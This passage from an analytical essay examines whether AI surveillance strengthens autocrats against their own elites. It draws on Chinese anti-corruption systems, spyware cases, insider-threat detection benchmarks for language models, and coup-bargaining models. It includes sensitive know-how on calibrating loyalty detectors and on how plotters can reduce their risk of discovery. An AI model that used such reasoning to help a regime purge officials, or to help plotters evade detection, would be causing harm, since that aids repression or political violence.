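Zero Trust's developers said it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The article cites an estimate that the party disciplined more than 1.4 million people after Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. The trial covered 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country. At the national average rate, an area of that size would have produced about 14,000 cases without Zero Trust. This comparison is rough because the trial areas were poor and remote and may have had fewer officials than average.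 Still, the 8,721 cases don't show that Zero Trust found more than ordinary inspectors would have.

The system's developers had kept it far from the centres of power to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials, but they still met resistance. A discipline official in Jiangxi province said that no officials were willing to hand over the necessary data, although they usually did so under some pressure. Others questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers said that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had switched the system off by early 2019, and they saw little hope of a national rollout. The local authorities did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so the only accounts of the officials' motives come from people who wanted the system to continue.

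China's leaders have since pushed for more technology of this kind. In January 2026 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's anti-corruption body, again called for a digital inspection system. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that inspectors are building data centres and platforms to supervise how officials use their powers. A legal scholar quoted in the article wants clear limits on how the data is used, including compliance with China's privacy law.

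Most of the individual successes that officials have described are modest. In March 2025, inspectors in the northeastern city of Suihua used a DeepSeek model to analyse old-age subsidies and found payments still going to three dead people. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a paper for the Singapore research school RSIS, says this led them to discover collusion inside and outside the public service. Kam also writes that DeepSeek traced a bribe network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, work that would have taken people three months. The paper gives no place, date or source for that case, so it is weak evidence of what the software can do.

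In Zhejiang province, AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects, and in January 2025 inspectors detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets. *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects* reports that, according to state television, he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders and acted as a middleman in bribing the people who judged the bids. A local inspector said there were too many bids for his colleagues to check them all. The software seems to have pointed inspectors to a suspect, but the account comes from a government that wants its inspectors to look effective.

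Li Yong, the former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, was much more senior. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in August 2025 for bribery. Yang writes that investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections to find his links to business partners and subordinates. Yang calls this data analysis but doesn't say that AI did any of it, or that the analysis first brought Li under suspicion.

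A ruler could use such tools against disloyal allies with little modification. A map of an official's relatives, friends and business partners can help an investigator find a bribe, but also show whom a general might call on in a crisis. Evidence of corruption would be useful too, at least where bribery is as common as Thomas Christensen thinks it is near the top of China's army.

### Systems that look for disloyalty

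In 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute in eastern China, publicly claimed that it could measure loyalty. On 30 June, the eve of the Communist Party's anniversary, it posted a video of a researcher taking a test at a screen and receiving a score. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* quotes the accompanying text, which said the equipment combined facial expressions, brain-wave readings and skin conductivity.

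According to the institute, the equipment could show how well party members concentrated on political education, accepted it and mastered it. The institute also claimed to measure how grateful they felt to the party and how far they would follow its lead. The second claim goes well beyond the first, because a frightened official may concentrate hard on a lecture he despises, while a loyal one may be bored.

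The institute tried the system on 43 party members from its own research team, according to Asia Financial's summary of a report in The Times of London. They had good reason to look attentive, because their employer was testing them. Huang (2022), in *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*, describes the loyalty claim as a breakthrough if true. The institute deleted the post after a public outcry, in which some commenters called the idea high-tech brainwashing. No public evidence shows that the party later used the device.

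A simpler way to look for disloyalty is to search what officials write. Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described a possible example in the United States in April 2025. Two people told Reuters that Donald Trump's appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned managers about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. DOGE was reportedly introducing AI to monitor staff communications, including Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source said that staff had heard this.

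Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used such a system. After the story appeared, the EPA said it was looking at AI to improve its work, but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". The EPA did not directly say whether it was using AI to watch its workers. EPIC, an American privacy group, requested records from the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs to find out who was carrying out any such surveillance and with what systems.

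The EPA case shows that a government may need to build very little to monitor its officials' messages. The employer already has the Teams messages, and current language models can easily search them for hostile remarks. Even without any software, staff may have become more guarded, because one manager reportedly told them to be careful what they said, typed and did. However, the United States is not a dictatorship, and EPA staff are civil servants who have no way to remove a president.

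### Monitoring at the very top

Spyware has reached people of much higher rank. In 2021 England's High Court found that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, had used Pegasus against his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers and staff. She had fled to London and was fighting him over their children. The sheikh denied involvement. In Mexico, Pegasus infected the phone of Alejandro Encinas, a senior official and old friend of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, while Encinas was investigating abuses by the armed forces. Suspicion fell on the army, although the president denied that his government was spying.

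Other cases involve foreign spies or remain unclear. Spain's government announced in 2022 that Pegasus had infected the phones of its prime minister and defence minister in 2021. Investigators have not proved who did it. In Greece, the reported targets of another spyware program, Predator, included serving ministers and the head of the armed forces. A leaked list of possible Pegasus targets included a phone number belonging to Morocco's king, and journalists who studied the list thought his own security services had selected the number. The list does not prove that anyone infected his phone, and Morocco denied using Pegasus.

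These cases show that spyware can get into the phones of people at the top of a state, but not how often dictators use it on their allies. Confirming an infection usually requires an expert to examine the phone, and sending it to a foreign laboratory would make a general look disloyal. We therefore hear mostly about victims who live in democracies or have fled. No one has shown that AI read what the spyware collected in these cases, although using AI for this would now be cheap.

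Research on AI surveillance has a similar gap. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in countries including China, Russia and the United States. None of the six was built mainly to watch a ruling elite. The Chinese system is a policing platform used in Xinjiang, and the Russian one recognises faces in public places. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation to study, and they acknowledge that information on covert ones is incomplete.

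In China, the party's rules require inspectors to get the central leadership's approval before opening a case against a senior official. A national platform might therefore hold a minister's bank and travel records that inspectors could use only with Xi's approval. He may also have reports from the security services or from the unit that guards senior leaders, but outsiders don't know whether AI helps prepare them. Even after Zhang Youxia's fall, analysts can't tell what Xi had learned about him. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) gives several possible explanations, none of which would have required Xi to read private messages.

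## Can AI predict which insiders will turn on the ruler?

Software that reads everything insiders write and say still has to pick out the disloyal ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no system can do this reliably across a whole population. A prediction system gives each person a risk score, and the government must choose the score above which it treats someone as a threat. Lowering this threshold catches more real threats but also more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

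The dilemma is worst when threats are rare. In one example, a state screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is 99 percent accurate. If that means it judges 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of innocent people correctly, it will catch nearly all ten threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. About one in a thousand of the people flagged is a threat. The security services can either chase thousands of false leads and anger the public, or ignore a system they have paid for.

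Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is a little too strong, since a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms alongside the ten threats. But they also doubt anyone could predict human behaviour that precisely, because people adapt to surveillance and officials distort the data.

### Better odds in a small elite

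The system's flags are much more likely to be right if a ruler screens only his insiders, because plotters can make up a far larger share of an elite than dissidents do of a population. Suppose six of his 300 insiders are plotting, and the system catches 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal insiders (these numbers are invented). It will flag about 20 people, of whom about five are plotters.

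More generally, if p of n insiders are plotting, and the system catches a share h of the plotters and wrongly flags a share f of the loyal insiders, the share of flagged people who are plotters is

ph/(ph + (n − p)f)

| Plotters among 300 insiders | Plotters caught | Loyal insiders wrongly flagged | People flagged | Share of them who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 5% | 20 | 27% |
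| 6 | 90% | 1% | 8 | 65% |
| 6 | 90% | 20% | 64 | 8% |
| 6 | 50% | 5% | 18 | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 32 | 56% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 16 | 6% |
| 0 | – | 5% | 15 | 0% |

The false-alarm rate matters so much because loyal insiders heavily outnumber plotters. Even if Kim Jae-gyu and the two subordinates he told had all been among these 300 insiders, only about 15 percent of the people flagged would have been plotters.

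In most years there is probably no plot, and the ruler can't easily tell from a list of 15 or 20 flagged names whether there is one. If six insiders plot in one year out of ten, a yearly screening would raise about 155 flags over the decade, and about five would be correct.

A ruthless ruler could act even on these odds. Fifteen mistakes would hardly have deterred Stalin, whose police shot most of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

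A more careful ruler can check the names before acting. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that when people have to verify a national system's alerts, the alerts pile up and the system loses much of its speed, but a list of 20 names is short enough to avoid this problem. If investigators applied a second test with the same error rates to those 20, about five plotters and fewer than one loyal insider would remain. For that to happen, the two tests' errors would have to be unrelated, and a loyal general who often hunts with the plotters may look guilty in both.

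Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI can help confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect. They consider it far less reliable for searching through millions of people the state has no evidence against. Watching an elite falls in between, because the ruler knows every member and may have years of records on each, but doesn't know whom to suspect.

Missing some plotters may matter less in an elite too, because one captured plotter can name the others. Suppose the ruler sets a strict threshold that catches only 30 percent of plotters but wrongly flags just 0.5 percent of loyal insiders. He would accuse one or two loyal people and have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of the six plotters. Against a plot of two, his chance would be only 51 percent. These odds hold only if each plotter's chance of being caught is independent of the others', and real plotters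 may all take the same precautions. The captured plotter must also name the right people, and prisoners tortured in Stalin's purges often named the wrong ones.

However, wrongly accusing a member of the elite is more dangerous for the ruler than wrongly accusing an ordinary citizen. A shopkeeper can do little about it, but a general may have troops, friends among the other officers and now a motive to rebel. In the main example, a ruler who moves against everyone on the list removes about five plotters and wrongs about 15 loyal allies. If more than 37 percent of those allies turn against him, he has made more enemies than he removed. With a single plotter among the 300, the threshold is only 6 percent.

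The ruler could imprison everyone on the list, but their friends would remain free. He could instead quietly move flagged officers to posts without troops. That would provoke them less, but he would still lose good commanders, and some would guess why they had been moved.

The calibration argument is therefore weaker for elites than for populations, but it still applies. A loyalty prediction's usefulness to the ruler depends largely on the false-alarm rate, and the 5 percent in the example is only a guess.

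### How accurate are detectors today?

There is no good public evidence on how accurately AI predicts disloyalty in a ruling elite. The nearest substitute is research on insider threats in companies, meaning employees who misuse their access to steal files or do damage. Most of this research uses simulated data, partly because companies keep real records private.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from a simulated firm. In the main test, all ten identified both guilty employees, a disgruntled one who looked through other departments' files and a malicious one who copied data out of the company. The models differed much more in how many of 48 innocent employees they flagged during a quiet period before the misconduct. Most flagged one, about 2 percent, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81 percent. At those rates, most of the models would falsely accuse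 about six of 294 loyal insiders, and Llama would falsely accuse about 240.

The malicious employee also telephoned a colleague and then got into the colleague's account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight also flagged the colleague as suspicious. The two that cleared him, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, detected that he had been working normally from his usual devices at the same time. A plotter might be able to frame a loyal general in a similar way. Models have improved since this test, so newer ones may make this mistake less often.

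In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, also caught all four threats among 385 log entries. One of the models raised false alarms on slightly more than 10 percent of the ordinary entries, or about ten for each real threat. A program that flagged nothing would have classified about 99 percent of the entries correctly, so high accuracy can mean very little when threats are rare.

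Many published error rates are also for single events or days, not for people. For example, *Insight-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) defines the task as picking out malicious entries from a user's logs. Small error rates add up when a system watches the same people all year. If a system wrongly flags each loyal insider on one day in a thousand, it will flag about 31 percent of them at least once a year, or around 90 people in the example.

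*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports results per employee. Its best system found 81 percent of the guilty employees in CERT, a widely used simulated dataset, and 58 percent of the people it flagged were guilty. It raised about six false alarms a day, compared with about 80 for a simpler method.

CERT may make detection look too easy. In *Chimera* (2025), five security experts rated the realism of CERT's logs at 1.78 out of 5, largely because their text was close to meaningless. The experts gave 4.20 to a new dataset in which AI agents played the employees of three organisations. Four detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT and 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.) Three of the four flagged everything when trained on CERT and tested on the new data.

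A ruler who bought a system tuned on company employees or another country's officials could have the same trouble. Generals call one another at night and travel without notice as part of their jobs, but a system tuned on office workers might flag this as suspicious.

Even a detector trained on the right organisation may flag people for being unusual. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied a common design in which a language model learns what ordinary days look like, and a day gets a high score if the model predicts its records badly. The records included each employee's place in the organisation and personality scores, so the day's score partly reflected who the employee was. When Angdembay compared guilty employees' days of misuse with their own normal days, the day of misuse scored higher about 68 percent of the time, compared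 with 50 percent for guessing. Scoring only the records of what people did raised this to 85 percent.

A ruler will probably want to know why the system flagged a particular general. Developers often answer by pointing to patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse. When Angdembay removed five such patterns, the model's predictions got worse, but no worse on days of misuse than on normal days. The model used these patterns in its predictions, but they weren't specific to misconduct, so they would be a poor reason to arrest anyone.

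AI does even worse when it can only judge what a person says. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), language models used psychological theories of how liars talk to judge whether people's statements were true. They were right 54.6 percent of the time, about as often as humans are. Accuracy ranged from 50.9 to 58.8 percent depending on the theory.

The models classified 58.3 percent of statements as true. If half of the statements were lies, the models caught about 46 percent of the lies and misclassified about 37 percent of the true statements as lies. Suppose 300 insiders swear loyalty to the ruler and six of them are lying. At those rates, the models would flag about 112 people, including about three of the liars.

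The choice of theory also changed how often the models classified statements as truthful, from 88 percent with one theory to 32 percent with another. Whoever writes a loyalty detector's instructions could therefore determine, perhaps without realising it, how many allies come under suspicion.

A ruler can go beyond single statements and compare what an official says with where the official goes and whom he meets, which should help. But on this evidence, a detector that only asked officials whether they were loyal, or studied how they said so, would be close to useless.

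### Misleading data

Insiders have strong reasons to hide what they think, so the data on them are worse than the data in these tests. Anastasopoulos and Lian draw on the economist Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification to argue that rulers who rely on displays of loyalty can badly misjudge how much discontent there is. The problem is probably worse in an elite, where people can win a ministry by praising the ruler or lose their career over a careless remark.

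In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls a related difficulty the "authoritarian data problem". People censor themselves under repression, so what they write contains less of the information an AI system needs to learn from. A state's AI should therefore perform worse as the state becomes more repressive.

Yang tested this on Chinese censorship by using a Chinese social media company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. He found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. The drop was larger in political crises, when people reveal their true preferences, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic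 regimes?* (2023). A ruler may most need to know who is loyal during such a crisis.

Farrell reports that adding more posts from censored platforms barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the activist Nathan Law (2026) is more skeptical of this remedy, because the coded language people use on Weibo often differs from how they write on foreign platforms. Human censors therefore still make the final decision in unclear cases.

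A ruler who wants to train a loyalty detector lacks this partial remedy, because no free country has many messages in which his own generals discuss whether to overthrow him. He could use exiles' memoirs or the archives of fallen regimes, but those describe other people in other circumstances.

Yang's result may apply less to current language models than to the model he tested. The models in Flynt's study worked from written instructions and definitions of what to look for, without training on that firm's past cases, so a shortage of local examples affects such systems less. But self-censorship removes both the training examples and the traces of disloyalty that any system would need to find in the messages.

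Surveillance can make people more guarded even if they don't change their minds. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, some of whom were reminded that the government could see what they did online. The reminder raised the rate of refusal to answer sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points but had no effect on a question about working hours. The increase was 6.1 points among people who used foreign media and close to zero among the rest. Telling people that encryption protected their answers did not make them more open.

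Karpa's subjects were ordinary citizens, and answering a survey is much less dangerous than discussing how to remove a president. Still, people who used foreign media were normally more willing than others to answer, so surveillance silenced some of those who would otherwise have revealed the most. If well-informed insiders react the same way, AI monitoring would lose some of its best evidence.

A system that learns from examples also needs accurate records of who plotted in the past. The Cline Center's 281 recorded conspiracies cover the whole world since 1945, so a single ruler will have only a handful from his own regime. Purges would add many more examples, but a lot of them would be wrong. Soviet records from 1937 would list Marshal Tukhachevsky as a traitor, although a Soviet court later cleared him. KGB chairman Semichastny, who joined the plot against Khrushchev, would have counted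 as loyal until the day Khrushchev fell.

A system trained on purges might therefore learn whom the ruler fears. The rulers in Goldring and Matthews's sample purged founding members far more often than later arrivals, so the software could learn to flag founders. It would seem to work well, because the ruler would keep purging founders and each purge would count as a correct prediction.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the state measures. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If investigators look for phones that go offline together, plotters can leave theirs switched on at home. In Flynt's simulation, the malicious employee kept his messages deliberately neutral, and two of the ten models missed this but caught him on other evidence.

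These problems affect some kinds of data more than others. An insider can easily fake enthusiasm in a speech, but it is harder to fake a year of travel, payments and meetings while still doing his job. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found that a commercial Chinese censorship system made notably different decisions from human censors, and they concluded that the system's main strength was profiling large numbers of users. A ruler may likewise learn more from an insider's contacts and habits than from his declared opinions.

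### Predicting an intention and detecting a plot

Detecting a plot in progress is easier than predicting who will later join one. Plotters have to meet, sound out colleagues and arrange for troops to be in the right place, and these actions leave evidence. An intention to join a plot may leave none, and it may not exist yet when the prediction is made.

An insider's choice also depends on other people, as in Boix and Svolik's model. The same ally could stay loyal for years and then rebel after a pay cut or a rumour that others were leaving. Even a ruler who knew exactly what this ally was thinking now would not know what he would do months later. If Naunihal Singh is right that the officers who decide a coup's outcome mostly wait to see who is winning, many of them have no plan beforehand.

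The company tests are almost entirely about detecting misconduct. None of Flynt's ten models flagged a guilty employee before the misconduct began. That was the right result, because the simulated employees behaved normally until then. But it also means the test can't show whether AI can predict misconduct. Real officials might give some warning, for example by complaining more or withdrawing from colleagues, but plenty of loyal officials do the same when they are tired or passed over for promotion.

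AI is most likely to help against large, slow plots like the one against Khrushchev, because they give it many chances to detect changes in whom people meet. It would have had very little to detect before Kim Jae-gyu shot Park Chung-hee. Comparing each insider with his own past, as Angdembay's better measure does, would avoid flagging people just for being sociable.

Against small plots, a ruler may do better to list who could remove him and who has a reason to. The list would rely on facts about commands, grievances and coming dismissals, which are easier to establish than feelings. In Niger, General Tchiani would have been near the top in July 2023, when he was reportedly about to lose command of the presidential guard. But his command alone would also have put him on the list in March 2021, when his guard defended the palace against a coup attempt.

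## Does AI monitoring weaken the elite's threat to the ruler?

Even AI monitoring that often misjudges individuals can weaken the elite's threat to a ruler. Allies who want to remove the ruler have to recruit one another in secret, and each recruit has to accept the risk of failure. Monitoring makes recruiting more dangerous and punishment more certain for those who join a failed plot.

### Recruiting in secret

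The earlier table of plots' chances of staying secret used a simple formula. If a plot has n members and the ruler detects each one independently with probability p, the chance that he detects nobody is

(1 − p)^n

With eight plotters, the chance that the plot stays secret is 85 percent if p is 0.02 and 17 percent if p is 0.2. To have an even chance or better of staying secret, a plot can include no more than 34 people if p is 0.02, or three if p is 0.2.

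Monitoring is more likely to expose a slow plot than a quick one. If each of eight plotters has a 2 percent chance of being detected each month, their plot has only a 38 percent chance of staying secret for six months.

The formula treats the plot as lost once the ruler detects a single member. This used to understate some plots' chances, because a prisoner might stay silent or know only the person who had recruited him. If a plot of eight can survive losing one member, its chance of survival is 50 percent instead of 17 percent when p is 0.2. But a phone that holds a year of messages, contacts and locations can now expose everyone, and investigators may not need its owner to talk.

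Linked risks can also help plotters. Suppose all eight plotters use the same messaging app, and the ruler has a 20 percent chance of breaking into it. He will read either everyone's messages or nobody's, so the plot stays secret 80 percent of the time. Eight people who each make their own mistakes are in more danger, because one person's mistake is enough to expose the plot.

Plotters can reduce the risk of discovery by each talking to fewer people. Eight people who all talk to one another have 28 links between them, while a chain in which each person talks only to the next has seven. If each link carries a 2 percent risk of exposing the plot, it stays secret 57 percent of the time when everyone talks and 87 percent of the time in a chain. But people in a chain don't know how many others have joined, and they need that information most before risking their lives.

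### Punishing a failed rebellion

In Boix and Svolik's model, r is the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails. One can think of r as the severity of the punishment multiplied by the chance that the ruler identifies a given rebel. If the severity is 4 and he identifies one rebel in four, r is 1, as in the earlier example. If phone and location records let him identify every rebel, r rises to 4, even though the sentences are no harsher.

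An ally then needs an offer worth 2 instead of 0.5 before he will join. The chance of a successful rebellion falls from 0.58 to 0.33, and the patience the ruler needs to keep the bargain rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

| Punishment r | Offer an ally needs | Chance a rebellion succeeds | Patience the ruler needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
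| 6 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

A ruler with patience of 0.65 pays his allies when r is 1 but cheats them when r is 4. A ruler with patience of 0.9 keeps paying until r reaches about 7. So better punishment mostly changes the behaviour of rulers who were already fairly tempted to cheat.

The model has no recruiting stage, since each ally hears about the challenger's offer and decides alone. A simple way to add one is to multiply the chance of success by the chance that a plot of eight stays secret. The patience the ruler needs then becomes:

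| | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| p = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Better detection and surer punishment together break the bargain for a ruler whose patience is 0.9, though either alone falls just short. The true effect would probably be somewhat larger, because an ally who expects the plot to leak would also want a better offer before joining.

Even then, power-sharing can shrink instead of ending. Boix and Svolik note that the ruler and his allies may renegotiate the allies' share. With both changes, a ruler whose patience is 0.9 would not keep a promise to pay his allies the original 0.40 of the regime's income, but he would keep a promise to pay them 0.30, a quarter less.

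If the ruler and his allies can't agree on a new share, he cheats in every period. Boix and Svolik expect such regimes to be unstable, because the allies will leave as soon as an attractive challenger appears. Monitoring could remove much of that instability. In the example with both changes, a ruler who always cheats has about a 6 percent chance of losing office in each period. That is the same risk an honest ruler faced in the original example, when only crises made his allies consider rebelling.

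### Punishing loyal allies

Insiders gain less from loyalty if the ruler punishes the wrong people. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends selectorate theory to insiders who are unsure whether they will keep their places, both under the present ruler and after a coup. In the earlier example, a ruler with revenue of 100 could keep each of his ten allies by paying him 2, because each had only a one-in-five chance of keeping his place after a coup.

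This works only if the allies feel secure in their positions. If they think they have a 50 percent chance of surviving the next round of purges, the ruler has to pay each of them 4. If they think the chance is 20 percent, the same as after a coup, he has to pay each of them 10, which uses up all his revenue.

These are extreme levels of insecurity. If false alarms from a monitoring system led the ruler to dismiss 5 percent of his loyal allies each year, the price of loyalty would rise only from 2 to about 2.1. By this arithmetic, a ruler can tolerate many false alarms before his allies become expensive, although one wronged general with troops may still be dangerous.

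### When allies hear less from one another

Surveillance also makes insiders more careful about what they discuss, so each has a vaguer idea of what a challenger is offering. One might expect this confusion to protect the ruler, but in Boix and Svolik's model it can help or hurt him. They write ε for the largest error an ally can make in estimating the offer. A rebellion succeeds if the offer is worth more than

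θ∗ = ρ∗(r + b) + ε(2ρ∗ − 1)

where ρ∗ is again the fraction of allies who must join. When ρ∗ is exactly one half, as in the main example, the last term is zero and the noise makes no difference. When a rebellion needs more than half the allies, noise makes it less likely to succeed, and when it needs fewer, noise makes it more likely.

Noise leaves some allies too optimistic about the challenger and others too pessimistic. The optimists may be enough for a rebellion that needs only a minority of allies, but the pessimists can stop one that needs a large majority.

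The effects are small in the example. If ε rises from almost nothing to 1, the chance of success falls by about 6 percentage points against a ruler who holds 0.3 of all power, when two thirds of the allies must rebel. Against a ruler who holds 0.1, when two fifths must rebel, the chance rises by about 3 points. By comparison, raising r from 1 to 4 lowered the chance by 25 points. However, the model assumes that every ally hears something about the offer. If monitoring silences people so thoroughly that most allies never learn a challenger exists, it protects the ruler more than the formula implies.

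### Smaller coalitions in 65 autocracies

The most direct evidence on AI and ruling elites comes from a conference paper, *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026). In its account, a ruling party watches its members and tells the dictator who is discontented. A ruler who can learn this from surveillance depends less on party bosses, so he can share power with fewer people. Insiders who know they are being watched also hide their opinions and talk less to one another, which makes it harder for them to bargain as a group.

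Martínez Pérez studied 65 authoritarian regimes, mostly outside the rich world, from 2000 to 2023, comparing each regime with itself over time and controlling for changes that affected all regimes in the same year. Adoption of AI surveillance was associated with smaller ruling coalitions, more cohesive ruling parties, more personal rule and fewer parliamentary seats for opposition parties. In the version presented in September 2026, Martínez Pérez adds that the elite's bargaining power fell.

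The paper's abstracts give the direction of these changes but not their size. The size matters because a small loss of bargaining power might cost allies some income without making the ruler safe from them.

Local branches of ruling parties grew stronger, which we might not expect if algorithms were replacing parties. Martínez Pérez argues that rulers turn these branches into tools for controlling territory. If so, a party could lose its power to restrain the ruler even as its members did more work for him.

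### What the surveillance index measures

The data on surveillance come from Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which lists countries whose governments have acquired AI surveillance tools, according to public sources. It lists 97 of the 179 countries it covers.

| Type of tool | Countries |
|---|---|
| Public facial recognition | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 69 |
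| Smart or safe cities | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | 38 |

All four are mainly for watching the public. A ruler could turn some of them on his allies, for instance by using city cameras to follow a general's car, but the index doesn't record whether any ruler has. It also doesn't cover spyware on officials' phones or software that reads their email.

Feldstein last updated the index in March 2022, before language models could read an entire elite's messages for a few thousand dollars. If public cameras did weaken elites, tools aimed directly at insiders could weaken them more, but the study can't establish this because it didn't measure those tools.

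The dates are also a problem, because most of the index's sources are from 2017 to 2022, while the study begins in 2000. The comparison of regimes before and after adoption therefore probably depends heavily on the study's last few years, which leaves little time for changes inside a ruling elite to appear.

A government that buys a surveillance system may also fail to use it well. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) describes several disappointing projects. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". He also quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who found almost no rigorous evidence on what Chinese surveillance platforms achieve outside China.

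Surveillance equipment that barely works could still frighten insiders who think it works well. Unless it frightens them, it is hard to see how such equipment would shrink a ruling coalition, and the link Martínez Pérez found may have another cause.

### Which came first?

A ruler who is already gaining power may buy more surveillance, which can make it look as if the surveillance strengthened him. For example, a president might push out his strongest rivals in 2016, gain control of the interior ministry's budget as a result, and buy a camera network in 2018. His coalition would shrink and his rule would become more personal around the time of the purchase, but the cameras would not have caused either change. Comparing the same regime over time doesn't solve this problem, because the president's power and his purchases both changed during that period.

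Feldstein's work makes this worry more serious. He finds that restrictions on political freedom are strongly associated with later abuse of surveillance technology. He also names security threats as an important reason governments buy these systems. A frightened ruler might buy cameras and purge his government in the same year for the same reason. Of the 97 countries in the index, 52 are democracies, which suggests that many governments buy the tools for purposes other than controlling a ruling elite.

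*Targeting Loyalty*, a companion paper by Martínez Pérez, uses the same index and 65 regimes to study welfare. It finds that AI surveillance is associated with less universal welfare, more clientelism (trading benefits for political support) and more political exclusion from public services. Surveillance may cause these changes as well as the shrinking coalitions, but we would also expect them if some rulers were concentrating power in general and buying surveillance as they did so.

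Looking at the years just before each regime adopted the tools would help test Martínez Pérez's explanation. If coalitions were already shrinking, surveillance can't have started the process, although it might have sped it up. If they were stable until the regime adopted the tools, the explanation would look much stronger.

### Is the elite loyal or afraid?

*Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that even an elite with a large share of power may fail to check a dictator if its members can't agree on when or how to challenge him. By this argument, a more cohesive ruling party, whose members trust one another more, should be better able to restrain him. But Martínez Pérez finds more cohesion together with less elite bargaining power and more personal rule.

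The likely explanation is that the party is uniting around the ruler, or appears to be. Outsiders judge a party's cohesion largely by what its members say and do in public, and frightened people rarely disagree openly. By Martínez Pérez's argument, surveillance should increase preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, so some of the measured cohesion may be feigned.

Ministers and generals may be especially likely to hide what they think, because they usually know more about a regime's failures than anyone else. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, the study of Kazakhstan, draws on a model by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik in which informed citizens censor themselves more than uninformed ones. Speaking honestly is riskier for informed citizens because they know how far the facts differ from the official version.

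Whether elite cohesion comes from loyalty or fear matters most when the ruler gets into trouble. Loyal allies will defend him, while frightened ones may desert him once they think he can no longer punish them. Khrushchev's colleagues would have scored high on a measure of public unity in April 1964, when they celebrated his seventieth birthday with lavish praise and a medal, but they removed him six months later. Fear can still keep a ruler in office for a long time if nobody is confident enough to desert first.

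### Earlier studies of digital repression

Research that predates current AI systems gives mixed results. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) measured how much dictatorships censored, monitored or shut down the internet and social media between 2000 and 2017. Regimes that did more of this were less likely to collapse. A regime one unit higher on the paper's scale, slightly more than a standard deviation, was 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average chance of 3.7 percent.

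The effect was close to zero when comparing each regime with itself over time. A dictatorship that increased its digital repression did not clearly become safer, so the difference between regimes may come from other traits of the heavily repressive ones. Even that difference was not statistically significant under two other common methods.

This study provides little evidence about the leader's allies. Coups accounted for only about 9 percent of regime collapses between 2001 and 2017, which would be about four of the 41 collapses in the sample. The study also counts only the end of a whole regime, so it would miss a palace coup that left the same party or army in charge. Monitoring might therefore weaken a leader's colleagues considerably without changing how long the regime lasts.

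Frantz and colleagues also report two results that bear on elites indirectly. More digital repression lowered the chance of a protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Fewer protests give elites fewer opportunities like the one Tokayev took in Kazakhstan, when unrest helped him force out Nazarbayev. Torture and political killings also tended to rise when regimes increased digital repression. If the same happens inside the elite, better information would make punishment both more certain and harsher.

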